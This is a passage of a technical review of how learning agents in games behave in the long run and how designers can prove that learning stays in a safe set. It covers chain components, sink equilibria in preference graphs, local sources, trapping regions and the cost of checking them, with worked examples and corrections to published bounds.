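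Accepting approximate equilibria makes the problem worse. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. Milionis and colleagues prove that for some games no rule has exactly the ε-equilibria as its chain recurrent set, and their numerical results extend this to ε of about 0.09. Some of these games are non-degenerate. Random changes to the payoffs, much smaller than ε, turn the exact equilibria into isolated points, but the ε-equilibria still form a thick ring with a hole in it. The hole closes at some ε between 0.09 and 0.12, and the proof no longer works.

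Convergence in the theorem requires every chain recurrent point to be an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that if each trajectory only had to end at an equilibrium, moving straight to one chosen equilibrium would work in every game, including this one, but it fails the stricter requirement. If all the equilibria on the loop are fixed points, tiny jumps can carry the system along the loop, away from the chosen equilibrium. One more jump takes it off the loop, and learning returns it to the chosen equilibrium by the direct path. The points on that path are therefore chain recurrent but not equilibria.

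### The cost of computing a convergent rule

Moving straight to an equilibrium requires first locating an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a convergent rule can also be locally tractable, meaning that the time to compute each step grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. This definition doesn't limit the number of steps, which may be very large.

For the straight-line rule, they show that this would provide an efficient way to find Nash equilibria. One step from any starting point gives the direction of a line that contains the equilibrium, and an efficient algorithm can find it on that line. Computer scientists believe that finding equilibria is hard in general (P ≠ PPAD). A more complicated rule, which divides the strategy space into regions and steers towards a different equilibrium in each, would imply NP = RP, which is equally unlikely.

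Biggar and colleagues also prove a result that bears more directly on safety proofs. Suppose a learning rule converged to equilibrium in every game and had a Lyapunov function, and a computer could evaluate both efficiently. An inspector could then use the function to confirm at each step that learning was making progress. But finding an equilibrium would then reduce to local search, the method of making improvements until none is left. That would imply PPAD = CLS, which most experts think is false. Because the result concerns rules that work in every game, it doesn't rule out Lyapunov functions for narrower classes of games. Potential games, for example, have a simple one.

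No one knows whether a locally tractable rule could converge in every game without such a function. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule would imply P = PPAD, but they also show why a proof may be difficult. The obvious strategy is to query the rule at a moderate number of points and work out an equilibrium from the answers. However, they construct convergent rules for which querying doesn't help, because the questioner could have calculated the answers alone.

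### Chain components as a safety test

These results mean that an inspector cannot judge a system's long-run safety by checking only its Nash equilibria. The chain components include everywhere learning can end up. If they all lie inside the safe set, Conley's theorem guarantees that every exact trajectory ends up safe, and Benaim's theorem extends this to noisy learning with shrinking steps.

Few systems would pass such a test, because unstable fixed points count as components too. A weaker test requires only that every sink component lies in the safe set. Long-run behaviour is then safe if noise eventually moves learning away from every other component. This assumption is necessary because, at the critical exploration rate, many exact trajectories stop at the 0.878 point, which is not a sink.

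Neither test covers what happens before the agents reach a component. The job-choosing agents can dip below the 85 per cent standard before reaching a safe sink component. Conley's function V decreases throughout such a dip, because it measures progress towards a component, not distance from the edge of the safe set. The theorem also gives no time limit for reaching a component.

In the guard and smuggler's game, no safe set smaller than the whole square passes the weaker test. Suppose the guard must choose each gate at least 20 per cent of the time. Exact trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium always do this, but chain recurrence does not distinguish them from trajectories that violate the requirement. This caution is justified for agents that use multiplicative weights, because their strategies spiral out to the edge of the square.

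Chain recurrence can also make a system look safer than it is, because it allows only for errors that shrink to nothing, while real errors have a definite size. For the delivery robots, the yard and the fire exit are separate sink components. Suppose that after each unit of time, an error can change both robots' probabilities of choosing the yard by up to ε. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, learning raises these probabilities by at most 0.095 per unit of time. If ε is 0.1, repeated errors in the same direction can take the robots from the yard to the fire exit. If ε is 0.09, robots that start in the yard stay above about 0.79 whatever the errors. An inspector with a reliable bound on the errors could therefore prove more than chain recurrence alone can establish.

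### Brittleness and Morse decompositions

Milionis and colleagues use chain recurrence to prove their theorem but conclude that it is not the right tool for analysing learning in games. They call the chain recurrent set "brittle" because a small change in the learning rule can change it completely. Learning rules are rough models of how agents behave, so a useful description of where learning ends up should still hold when the rules change slightly.

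The change can be large, as the guard and smuggler example shows. If they use softmax Q-learning with a positive exploration rate, however small, the equilibrium becomes the only chain recurrent point at which each still uses both gates.

Milionis and colleagues prefer Morse decompositions. A Morse decomposition is a finite, ordered collection of separate sets, and learning outside these sets always moves from a higher set towards a lower one. It can group several chain components and the paths between them into a single set, so an inspector can leave out details that depend on the exact learning rule.

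For example, suppose job-choosing agents have equal probabilities of taking the joint job, and their exploration rate is between 0.31 and 0.33. Depending on the rate, there are two, one or no fixed points at probabilities between 0.8 and 0.95. But at every rate in this range, agents that start above 0.95 move down into that interval, and any that leave it fall below 0.8 and continue to solo work. A description with one set for whatever stays in the interval and a lower set for solo work therefore remains correct when the fixed points merge and disappear.

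The drawback of this robustness is that the description does not determine whether agents in the interval will stay there, which anyone relying on joint work needs to know. To find out, an inspector would have to measure the exploration rate precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 0.3213.

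## Predicting long-run behaviour from the preference graph

Finding the chain components of a learning rule generally requires analysing its equations in a high-dimensional space. But the underlying game is often finite, with a few agents choosing among a few actions each, so the number of action combinations is limited. In 2019, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed predicting the replicator dynamic's long-run behaviour from a graph of these combinations. This works exactly for some classes of games, but in others learning reaches states that the graph does not predict.

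### From payoffs to arrows

The preference graph has one node for each pure strategy profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if they differ in a single agent's action and that agent's payoff is at least as high in the second profile. Equal payoffs give arrows in both directions. An arrow's weight is the agent's gain in payoff, but many results use only the arrows' directions.

A sink equilibrium is a group of profiles with no arrow leading out, in which a path of arrows leads from each profile to every other. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced the concept in 2005. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium. The job-choosing agents' game has two, each a single profile. In one, both agents choose joint work, and in the other, both choose solo work. In the guard and smuggler's game, the arrows form a cycle through all four profiles, so the whole graph is one sink equilibrium.

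Learning agents also use mixed strategies, so Biggar and Shames map each group of pure profiles to a region of the strategy space, called the group's content. A mixed profile belongs to the content if every pure profile to which it gives positive probability is in the group. The content of a single profile is one point, and the content of the guard and smuggler's sink is the whole square. In both games, the contents of the sinks are exactly the sink chain components.

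### Two drones and three landing pads

Suppose two drones each choose one of three landing pads. If they choose the same pad, both get 0. Otherwise each gets 1 or 2, depending on the other's choice. The table lists drone 1's payoff first.

| | Drone 2: A | Drone 2: B | Drone 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone 1: A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Drone 1: B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Drone 1: C** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

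Lloyd Shapley used a game of this form in 1964 to show that fictitious play, in which each agent chooses its best reply to the other's past play, need not reach a Nash equilibrium. When drone 1 uses pad A and drone 2 uses pad B, drone 2 gains by moving to C. Drone 1 then gains by moving to B, and so on:

$$AB \to AC \to BC \to BA \to CA \to CB \to AB$$

None of these six profiles has any other arrow leading out, so together they form a sink equilibrium. The three profiles in which the drones share a pad have only outgoing arrows, so this is the only sink. Its content is the six edges of the cycle. On each edge, one drone stays with one pad and the other chooses between the two remaining pads.

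Now suppose pad A is so small that two drones would crash there, while on the other pads one would only have to wait. The unsafe profile AA lies outside the sink. The content of the cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, so if learning starts close enough to the cycle, the probability of a crash shrinks to zero.

This does not cover every starting point. If both drones run the same software and begin with the same probabilities, their probabilities stay equal. Under the replicator equation, they then converge to the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each drone chooses each pad a third of the time and they crash in one round out of nine. The equilibrium is unstable, but drones that start near it with strategies differing by one in a million take about 23 time units to differ by 0.1.

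If the unsafe profile were BC, which is on the cycle, learning would keep returning to it. The stays at each profile also get longer. Adding up the payoffs that each action has accumulated shows that, close to the cycle, the lengths of successive stays satisfy

$$T_{n+3} = 2T_{n+2} + T_{n+1} + T_n$$

Each stay is therefore about 2.55 times as long as the one before, and each stay at BC is about 273 times as long as the previous stay there. An inspector who arrived while the drones were at a safe profile could watch for a very long time without seeing them leave it. Exploration would limit how long the stays become, because it keeps every action's probability above zero.

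### What every attractor contains

In 2023, Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains the content of at least one sink equilibrium. Attractors cannot overlap, so a game has at most as many attractors as sink equilibria. Until then, nobody had shown that the number of attractors was finite.

The proof uses the fact that, after a change of variables, the replicator dynamic preserves volume, like the flow of an incompressible fluid. An attractor in the interior of the strategy space would require the volume around it to shrink, so every attractor must reach the boundary, where at least one agent never plays one of its actions. There the agents play a smaller game, to which the same argument applies. Repeating the argument shows that every attractor contains a pure profile. Along an arrow, only one agent's strategy changes, and learning moves it in the arrow's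 direction. The attractor therefore also contains everything reachable from that profile by following the arrows, including a sink.

An inspector can use this theorem to reject a system quickly. If every sink contains an unsafe profile, no attractor lies inside the safe set. Approving a system is harder, because an attractor may be larger than the sink it contains.

Biggar and Shames proved that the match is exact in two-player zero-sum games: each game has a single sink, whose content is the only attractor. The attractor therefore depends on the directions of the arrows and not on their weights. In their three-action example, the payoff change that switched the first player's actions reversed no arrow, so the attractor stayed the same. That attractor is the content of eight of the nine profiles and so contains both outcomes, which makes the prediction in this game reliable but not very precise.

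They had conjectured that attractors and sinks match one to one in every game.

### Local sources

Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this conjecture in 2025. Their counterexamples rely on what they call a local source. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can stay in its lane or switch to the other. They can pass if exactly one switches, but if both switch at once, they block each other again, this time in front of an emergency door.

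An arrow leads from the profile in which both robots stay to each of the two profiles in which only one has switched. No arrow leads to the unsafe profile, in which both have switched, because neither robot would move there while the other kept its action fixed. If the robots also have other actions that give them a path of arrows back to the profile in which both stay, the sink can contain these three profiles but not the unsafe one.

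Learning agents can change their strategies at the same time, however. Let p and q be the robots' probabilities of switching lanes. If passing is worth 1 and blocking is worth 0, the replicator equation among these four profiles is

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \dot{q} = q(1-q)(1-2p)$$

If p and q start equal and small, both rise to 1/2, where the robots block the emergency door a quarter of the time. Any attractor that contains the starting profile must also contain this end point, which lies outside the content of the sink.

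The robots can leave the content even if their starting probabilities are not exactly equal. The ratio of p(1 − p) to q(1 − q) stays constant along each trajectory. If both probabilities start small and one is twice the other, the probability that the robots block the door peaks at about 8.5 per cent before one of them gives way.

The profile in which both robots stay is a local source. A point in the sink's content is a local source if it lies in some smaller game that the content does not fully cover, and every agent gains at that point by switching to any of that game's actions it is not using. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the content of a sink with a local source is never an attractor.

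A local source can also merge two sinks into one attractor. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and each gets 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From the profile 000, every arrow leads to a profile with a single 1, and no arrow leads on from there. The graph therefore has no path from 000 to 111. But if all three agents choose 1 with the same probability w, the replicator equation reduces to

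$$\dot{w} = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so w rises from a small starting value towards 1/2. From there, even a tiny upward error in all three probabilities makes w continue to 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou build this into a larger game in which 000 and 111 belong to different sinks. Any attractor that contains the sink with 000 must also contain the sink with 111, so the game has two sinks but only one attractor. They also construct a two-player game with the same property by linking several smaller games.

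An unsafe profile in one sink can therefore threaten a system that starts in another, even though no path of arrows connects them.

### Conditions that restore the match

For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou found a condition on the payoffs that prevents such escapes. They consider every two-by-two part of the game with three profiles in the sink and one outside it. In each part, they start from the profile diagonally opposite the outside one and add up what each agent would gain by switching alone. If the sum is never positive, the sink is pseudoconvex, and its content is an attractor.

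In the corridor, each robot gains 1 by switching alone, so the sum is 2 and the condition fails. For the drones, the profile opposite AA can be BC, where drone 2 would gain 1 by moving to A and drone 1 would lose 1 by doing so, so the sum is zero. The other cases give the same result, so the drones' cycle is pseudoconvex.

The condition works because these sums govern how the probability of an outside profile changes. Let z_α be the probability that the agents play profile α. Under the replicator dynamic,

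$$\dot{z}_\alpha = z_\alpha \sum_\beta z_\beta\, \Phi(\beta,\alpha), \qquad \Phi(\beta,\alpha) = \sum_i \left[u_i(\alpha_i;\beta_{-i}) - u_i(\beta)\right]$$

Φ(β, α) adds up what each agent would gain at profile β by switching, on its own, to its action in α. For a crash at AA, Φ is −1 or −2 at the four cycle profiles where one drone uses pad A, and 0 at the other two. The drones therefore crash less and less often as they go around the cycle, provided they are close to it.

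*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extends this idea to any number of agents. In the paper, a set of profiles is resilient to aggregate deviations if Φ(β, α) is never positive for any β inside the set and any α outside it. In a game without ties, the content of such a set is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. If Φ is strictly negative for all such pairs, the result also holds for a wider family of learning rules.

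Neither condition is necessary. If drone 2's payoff at BA rose from 2 to 3, the sum at BC would be 1 and the cycle would no longer be pseudoconvex, but it would still be an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that a sink consisting of a simple cycle is always an attractor, whatever the weights of its arrows. An inspector can therefore tell that the drones' cycle is an attractor from the directions of the arrows alone.

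They also provide a test of whether a cycle with arrows leading out is stable. Each arrow of the cycle has a matrix that updates the agents' accumulated payoffs up to the next switch. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a full lap. The cycle is stable if the product has a single dominant eigenvalue that is real and greater than 1, and the payoffs in its eigenvector make the agents follow the cycle. For the drones, this eigenvalue is 273, so each stay is 273 times as long as it was one lap earlier. A cycle that passes the test attracts an open set of starting points but may not be an attractor, because other nearby starting points can lead away from it.

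In general, the directions of the arrows are not enough to predict long-run behaviour. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three agents and two actions each, in which no arrow leads from any of seven profiles to the eighth. Yet learning can start arbitrarily close to the content of the seven, with every action in use, and drift away from it. The escape occurs near the centre of one face of the cube of strategies, where one agent gains by switching before the other two have moved away from the centre. This happens under every learning rule in the family they study. If the eighth profile were unsafe, an inspector who looked only at the arrows would wrongly approve the system.

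Biggar and Papadimitriou conjecture that every sink that fails to attract contains a local source, but it is still unknown whether they are right. Abbadi and colleagues' example does not disprove the conjecture, because it has a mixed local source, though no pure one.

### Closed sets of actions and noisy learning

Most of these theorems concern differential equations without noise. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) studies agents that update in steps from noisy estimates of their payoffs. Each agent keeps a running score for each action and favours actions with high scores, while a penalty discourages it from concentrating on one action too quickly. Multiplicative weights is one such learning rule.

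One theorem concerns sets in which each agent has its own list of permitted actions and every combination of these actions is allowed. Such a set is closed under better replies if any agent that leaves it while the others stay loses by doing so. The theorem states that such a set is stable and attracting under noisy learning exactly when it is closed under better replies. It covers agents that observe only the reward of the action they took. Methods like multiplicative weights approach the set at a geometric rate, and methods that use projection reach it in a finite number of steps.

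This suggests a way to keep learning agents from taking up an unsafe action. A designer who controls the rewards could penalise the action so heavily that no agent gains by using it while the others stick to safe actions. The safe actions then form a closed set, and agents that start by using the unsafe action rarely enough should give it up. But the theorem does not rule out a second closed set of unsafe actions, which could attract agents that start near it.

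The theorem doesn't help with the drones either. Every pad appears somewhere on their cycle, so the only closed set of the required form is the whole game.

Abbadi and colleagues report a gap in the proof that closed sets attract. The proof uses a function that does not always correctly measure how far learning is from the set. The repairs they describe, including their own, apply to continuous time, so the result for learning in discrete steps is less certain than the theorem suggests.

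### How likely each sink is

When a game has several sinks, an inspector also needs to know which one learning will reach. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) calculates the probability of reaching each one. It treats learning as a random walk that follows each arrow out of a profile with probability proportional to the arrow's weight. The walk is meant to approximate noisy replicator learning that starts close to a pure profile.

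In the job example, suppose A takes the joint job and B does not. A would gain 2 by switching to the solo job, and B would gain 1 by switching to the joint job. The walk therefore ends in solo work with probability 2/3. If all four pure profiles are equally likely starting points, the overall probability of solo work is 1/4 + (1/2)(2/3), or about 58 per cent. Starting the replicator equation at a random mixed profile gave about 74 per cent, so the probability depends heavily on where the agents start.

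The outcome also depends on the noise. Without it, agents that start equally close to the corner where only A takes the joint job always end in solo work.

For larger graphs, the algorithm first collapses each sink into a single node. The probability of reaching a given sink from a profile is the weighted average of the probabilities from the profiles its arrows lead to, so the algorithm can find these probabilities by solving a system of linear equations. Ties complicate this, because an agent with nothing to gain switches only very slowly. If ties are the only way out of a group of profiles, the walk settles into a steady pattern inside the group before it leaves. The algorithm replaces such a group with one node and sets the probability of each exit according to how much time the walk spends next to it. The running time grows no faster than the number of arrows to the power 4/3.

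Starting points spread over mixed strategies require simulation. Hakim and colleagues generated random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions each, and ran noisy replicator learning from many sampled starts on a laptop. They treated the estimated probabilities as settled once they were within 1 per cent of the final estimate in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). This shows that the estimates stopped changing, but they could look settled long before a rare, unsafe outcome appeared in the samples.

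### The size of the graph

Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ profiles. Their payoff table has 10¹¹ entries, which take up 800 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Every profile has 90 neighbours, so the graph has 4.5 × 10¹¹ arrows if there are no ties. An eleventh agent would multiply the number of profiles by ten.

Hakim and colleagues show that the time needed to find all sinks grows almost in proportion to the size of the payoff table. This is about as efficient as possible for a method that must read the whole table, but someone must first obtain the payoffs. Trying each of the roughly 10¹⁰ profiles once, at a thousand per second, would take 116 days, and noisy payoffs would require many repetitions. Searching for a set that is resilient to aggregate deviations takes far more computation, because it means comparing pairs of profiles, of which there are about 10²⁰.

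Many systems have a shorter description. If the ten agents form a ring and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its two neighbours' actions, 10,000 numbers describe the whole game, but the graph still has 10¹⁰ profiles. Finding sinks from such short descriptions is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No efficient method is known.

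Large games may be simpler than the worst case. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result by Johnston and co-authors about random games with many players and relatively few actions. Almost all such games that have a pure Nash equilibrium also have a path of arrows from every profile to one. In those games, if there are no ties, the only minimal attractors are strict equilibria. However, a real system's payoffs are not random, and the result does not bound how long learning takes to reach an equilibrium.

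Neural-network agents have no short list of strategies. One option is to select a finite number of trained policies and treat each as an action. α-Rank, a method for ranking game-playing programs, applies the preference graph this way. Biggar and Shames point out that α-Rank's validity depends on sinks being a good substitute for chain components, and the later discovery of local sources weakens that assumption.

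An inspector can follow arrows from the agents' current profile without building the whole graph. With ten agents and ten actions each, every step takes 90 payoff comparisons. If the walk reaches an unsafe profile, the inspector has found a sequence of individually profitable switches that leads there. If it doesn't, the agents may still be able to reach an unsafe profile by a path the inspector did not follow, or by several of them switching at once.

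## Trapping regions and the proof that learning stays in a safe set

Czechowski and Oliehoek propose a way to prove that learning stays safe without predicting where it will end up. They start with the designer's desired safe set and check whether learning can leave it. If it cannot, the agents can keep learning without supervision.

### The definition

Let T be a compact set of joint strategies, meaning a bounded set that includes its own edge. T is a trapping region for step size γ if

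$$x + \gamma F(x) \in \operatorname{int} T \quad \text{for every } x \in T$$

where int T is the interior, or T without its edge. Every update that starts in T ends in T, so the next one starts there too, and learning never leaves.

If T is also convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it contains a fixed point of learning, though perhaps an unstable one.

Every update from a point in T must end in the interior of T. Because T is compact and F is continuous, all the updated points are at least some positive distance d from the edge. Learning therefore stays in T even if every update contains an error, as long as each error is smaller than d.

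### Checking only the edge

A region contains infinitely many points, and checking even a coarse sample of its volume can take a lot of computation. Czechowski and Oliehoek prove that if the step size is small enough, we need only check that F points inwards on the region's edge. A trajectory that takes small steps has to come close to the edge before it can leave, and F points inwards there.

If T is a box, with a separate interval for each coordinate, this gives one inequality per face. For coordinate j of agent i's strategy, the two inequalities are

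$$F_{ij}(x) > 0 \text{ on the lower face}, \qquad F_{ij}(x) < 0 \text{ on the upper face.}$$

With larger steps, learning can move inwards from one edge of a region and overshoot the opposite edge. In the two-road game with b = 0.7, the share of drivers on the first road moves inwards from both ends of the interval from 0.35 to 0.95. But if a = 15, a single step takes the share from 0.95 to 0.31, below the interval's lower end.

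Czechowski and Oliehoek also calculate how small the steps must be. Let m be the smallest size of F_ij on the faces where it has to point inwards, and M the largest component of F anywhere in the box. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast F changes: at two points a distance d apart, F differs by at most Ld. The box is a trapping region if

$$\gamma < \frac{m}{L\,M}$$

Within a distance m/L of a face, F still points away from that face. From further away, one update moves the coordinate by at most γM, which is less than m/L, so the update cannot reach the face.

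Czechowski and Oliehoek say their method has the advantage of evaluating F only on the edge of the box. However, L and M must hold throughout the box. Without them, the check proves that some small step size is safe but does not determine which one.

### A box for the job-choosing agents

Suppose the job-choosing agents use softmax Q-learning with an exploration rate of 0.3, and consider the box where both take the joint job with a probability between 0.85 and 0.97. For A,

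$$F_A = p(1-p)\left[3q - 2 - 0.3\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

On the face p = 0.85, F_A is smallest at q = 0.85, where it is 0.0038. On the face p = 0.97, F_A is always negative and is closest to zero at q = 0.97, where it is −0.0039. B's faces give the same values by symmetry. If both agents start in the box, B will therefore meet its users' 85 per cent standard for as long as the two keep learning. With M = 0.050 and L = 0.96, the proof covers step sizes up to about 0.08. At an exploration rate of 0.32, F_A is negative at p = q = 0.85, so the box is no longer a trapping region.

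Without exploration, both probabilities would rise towards 1, so the box would have to extend to 1. There the replicator equation gives F = 0, so the inequality fails even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Hirota avoids this problem by using as coordinates the logarithms of the ratios between the target action's probability and those of the alternatives. A probability of 1 then lies at infinity, so the box needs no upper face.

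### Algorithm 1: splitting the faces

In this example the worst point on each face is easy to find, but when it is not, Algorithm 1 can be used to check the face. It evaluates F_ij at the centre of the face. If the sign is wrong, the box is not a trapping region and the algorithm stops. If the sign is right and the magnitude of F_ij exceeds L times half the face's diameter, F_ij cannot change sign anywhere on the face, so the face passes. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the face in half along its longest side and repeats the test on each half.

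On the face p = 0.85, it goes through these steps:

| Range of q | F_A at the centre | L × half the diameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85–0.97 | 0.0267 | 0.0573 | split |
| 0.91–0.97 | 0.0382 | 0.0287 | pass |
| 0.85–0.91 | 0.0153 | 0.0287 | split |
| 0.88–0.91 | 0.0210 | 0.0143 | pass |
| 0.85–0.88 | 0.0095 | 0.0143 | split |
| 0.865–0.88 | 0.0124 | 0.0072 | pass |
| 0.85–0.865 | 0.0066 | 0.0072 | split |
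| 0.8575–0.865 | 0.0081 | 0.0036 | pass |
| 0.85–0.8575 | 0.0052 | 0.0036 | pass |

The pieces are smallest near q = 0.85, where F_A is weakest.

In the extended version of their paper, Czechowski and Oliehoek prove that the algorithm confirms every box that satisfies the inequalities. If F points outwards anywhere on a face, the algorithm eventually finds such a point. In the remaining case, which they call internal tangency, F_ij reaches zero somewhere on a face without changing sign, and the algorithm may go on splitting forever.

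### Two learners that circle each other

Their main example has two agents, each of which controls one number. The first chooses ψ to reduce its loss ψ⁴ + εψθ, and the second chooses θ to reduce θ⁴ − εψθ. The system is a variant of the Dirac-GAN, a minimal model of two neural networks that train against each other. With gradient descent,

$$F_1 = -4\psi^3 - \varepsilon\theta, \qquad F_2 = -4\theta^3 + \varepsilon\psi$$

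The cubic terms pull both numbers towards zero, and the terms with ε make the agents chase each other around the origin.

Consider the square in which θ and ψ both lie between −r and r. On the side ψ = −r, F₁ equals 4r³ − εθ, and its minimum is r(4r² − ε), at θ = r. The smallest inward component of F is the same on the other three sides, so F points inwards on the whole boundary exactly when ε is below 4r². This limit is 0.04 for r = 0.1 and 0.16 for r = 0.2.

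The table compares the step-size bounds that Czechowski and Oliehoek report with the bounds their formula gives for exact values of m, L and M, where L = 12r² + ε and M = 4r³ + εr.

| r | ε | Margin m | Reported bound on γ | Bound from exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0046 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0079 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁷ | none |
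| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.00046 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

They also report that the algorithm rejected ε = 0.05 for the smaller square and ε = 0.2 for the larger one, which agrees with the exact limits.

Except at ε = 0.04, the reported bounds are valid but much lower than necessary. Czechowski and Oliehoek calculated them from quantities the algorithm produced as it ran. The bounds are probably so low because the algorithm stops splitting a piece as soon as it has proved any positive margin, however small. The bound is also too low in their model of two firms that learn how much to produce, where they report 0.0025 and exact values give about 0.09. A designer who relied on the reported bounds would make the agents learn far more slowly than safety requires.

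### A pass caused by rounding

At r = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, F₁ is exactly zero at the corner where ψ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1. An update from this corner leaves ψ at −0.1, on the edge of the square, whatever the step size, so the square is not a trapping region. Czechowski and Oliehoek nevertheless report that it passed.

This is a case of internal tangency, so with exact arithmetic Algorithm 1 would keep halving the piece next to the corner forever. Double-precision arithmetic cannot store 0.1 or 0.04 exactly, so it calculates 4 × 0.1³ − 0.04 × 0.1 as about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ instead of zero. After about 50 halvings, the two ends of the piece round to the same stored number, and this false margin is enough for the piece to pass. This would also explain the step-size bound of 10⁻¹⁷. With such a step size, updates near the edge of the square would be too small to change the stored numbers.

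The mistake is harmless here because a direct calculation shows that exact learning never leaves this square for any step size up to about 8. But an arbitrarily small push at the corner is enough to take learning outside. In a longer calculation, such as one through a neural network, rounding errors can accumulate and might hide a real escape.

The proof that Algorithm 1 works assumes "enough numerical precision", so a rigorous program has to control its rounding. Interval arithmetic does this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The false margin would then disappear, and the program would report that it could not decide. Exact fractions also work, and give a margin of exactly zero when r = 1/10 and ε = 1/25. Hirota's test also uses exact algebra. In the rock-paper-scissors game with an added coordination action, it certifies the starting point because the fraction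 4,413,675,765,625/417,942,208,512 is greater than 1.

*Safety Guarantees in Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2023), a short abstract of the same work, lists ε = 0.04 among the successes but omits the step-size bounds, so readers have no sign that anything is wrong. The abstract and the extended version also write the squares as [−0.1, 0.1]⁴ and [−0.2, 0.2]⁴, which are four-dimensional boxes, although the system has two variables. The published conference paper has the correct exponent, 2.

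### Whether a Lyapunov function is impossible here

Czechowski and Oliehoek use this example to argue that trapping regions work where Lyapunov functions cannot. They say that learning never reaches the origin, so no function can decrease along every trajectory until it gets there. But in continuous time, the squared distance from the origin does exactly that:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\psi^2+\theta^2\right) = -8\left(\psi^4+\theta^4\right)$$

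Every trajectory of the differential equation therefore converges to the origin.

The cycle comes from the finite steps. Close to the origin, each update multiplies the squared distance by about 1 + γ²ε². (The extended version's proof has 1 + γε, which is a slip.) The cubic terms reduce the squared distance by 8γ(ψ⁴ + θ⁴), which averages 6γR⁴ around a circle of radius R. The two effects balance at

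$$R = \varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma/6}$$

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.0046, the agents circle the origin at a distance of about 0.0003, in a square that extends to 0.1 on each side.

With a fixed step size, the squared distance to the origin decreases with every update that starts more than about 0.00034 away. This proves that learning from anywhere in the square ends up within roughly that distance of the origin. No function can decrease all the way to the origin, because the origin repels learning. The smallest square on which F points inwards extends to 0.05, so in this example the squared distance gives a much tighter guarantee than any square. Boxes are more useful when nobody knows a suitable function.

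### Algorithm 2 and the traffic lights

If there is no formula for F, for example because rewards come from a simulator, a program can still sample it. Algorithm 2 evaluates F at evenly spaced points on each face and passes the box if F points inwards at all of them. This is a proof only under an extra condition. Let D be the greatest distance from any point on a face to the nearest sample, and m* the smallest size of F_ij among the samples. The box is a trapping region for small enough steps if

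$$L\,D < m^*$$

because F then cannot change sign between samples.

Czechowski and Oliehoek applied Algorithm 2 to four junctions at the corners of a rectangle, 200 metres apart, in the traffic simulator SUMO. Each junction divides a 60-second cycle between two directions, and its strategy is how many seconds of green the first direction gets. Every two simulated hours, it adjusts this number to reduce the total time that vehicles spend on the roads leading to it. In the safe set, each direction gets at least 20 seconds, so the candidate region is the box [20, 40]⁴. The box has eight faces, each a three-dimensional cube, and the program took 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 samples on each face.

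F pointed inwards at all 1,000 points. The check took about half an hour on 32 processors. Simulating one trajectory for 500 learning steps took eight hours on one processor. The check finished sooner because it ran in parallel, but it used about 16 hours of processor time in total, twice as much as one trajectory. However, the check is meant to cover every starting point in the box indefinitely, while a trajectory tests one starting point for a limited time.

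Czechowski and Oliehoek conclude from this result that learning stays in the box if it starts there. They do not report L, D or m*, so there is no evidence that the sampling condition holds. If the five points in each direction include both ends, neighbouring samples are 5 seconds apart and some points on a face are 4.3 seconds from the nearest sample, so L would have to be below m*/4.3. The condition would fail if F differed by more than about 1.2m* between two neighbouring samples. They could have checked their existing samples for such a difference, although finding none would not have proved the condition.

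They expect the reward to be continuous, but the condition concerns F, the reward's slope. SUMO simulates individual vehicles, so a tenth of a second more green may decide whether a vehicle gets through or waits for the next cycle. The program estimated slopes by changing green times by exactly a tenth of a second, so the estimates may jump. The formula they print for this estimate also has the wrong sign. This is presumably a misprint, but a program that used it would swap inward and outward.

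The experiment is therefore good evidence that the box is safe for this traffic pattern, but not a proof.

### How the cost grows with the number of variables

For a box with N coordinates and sides of length 1, Czechowski and Oliehoek state that Algorithm 1 takes on the order of

$$N\,\big[\log(L/2m)\big]^{N-1}$$

operations. A direct count gives far more. In the worst case F is close to its minimum m across an entire face, and the algorithm has to cut the face into pieces of diameter 2m/L. That takes about L√(N−1)/2m pieces in each of the face's N − 1 directions. The logarithm in the stated formula is the number of halvings per direction, but k halvings produce 2ᵏ pieces. The worst-case total for all 2N faces is therefore

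$$2N\left(\frac{L\sqrt{N-1}}{2m}\right)^{N-1}$$

The table gives both counts for L/2m = 100, with logarithms to base 2.

| Coordinates N | Stated formula | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 42 million |
| 10 | 250 million | 4 × 10²³ |

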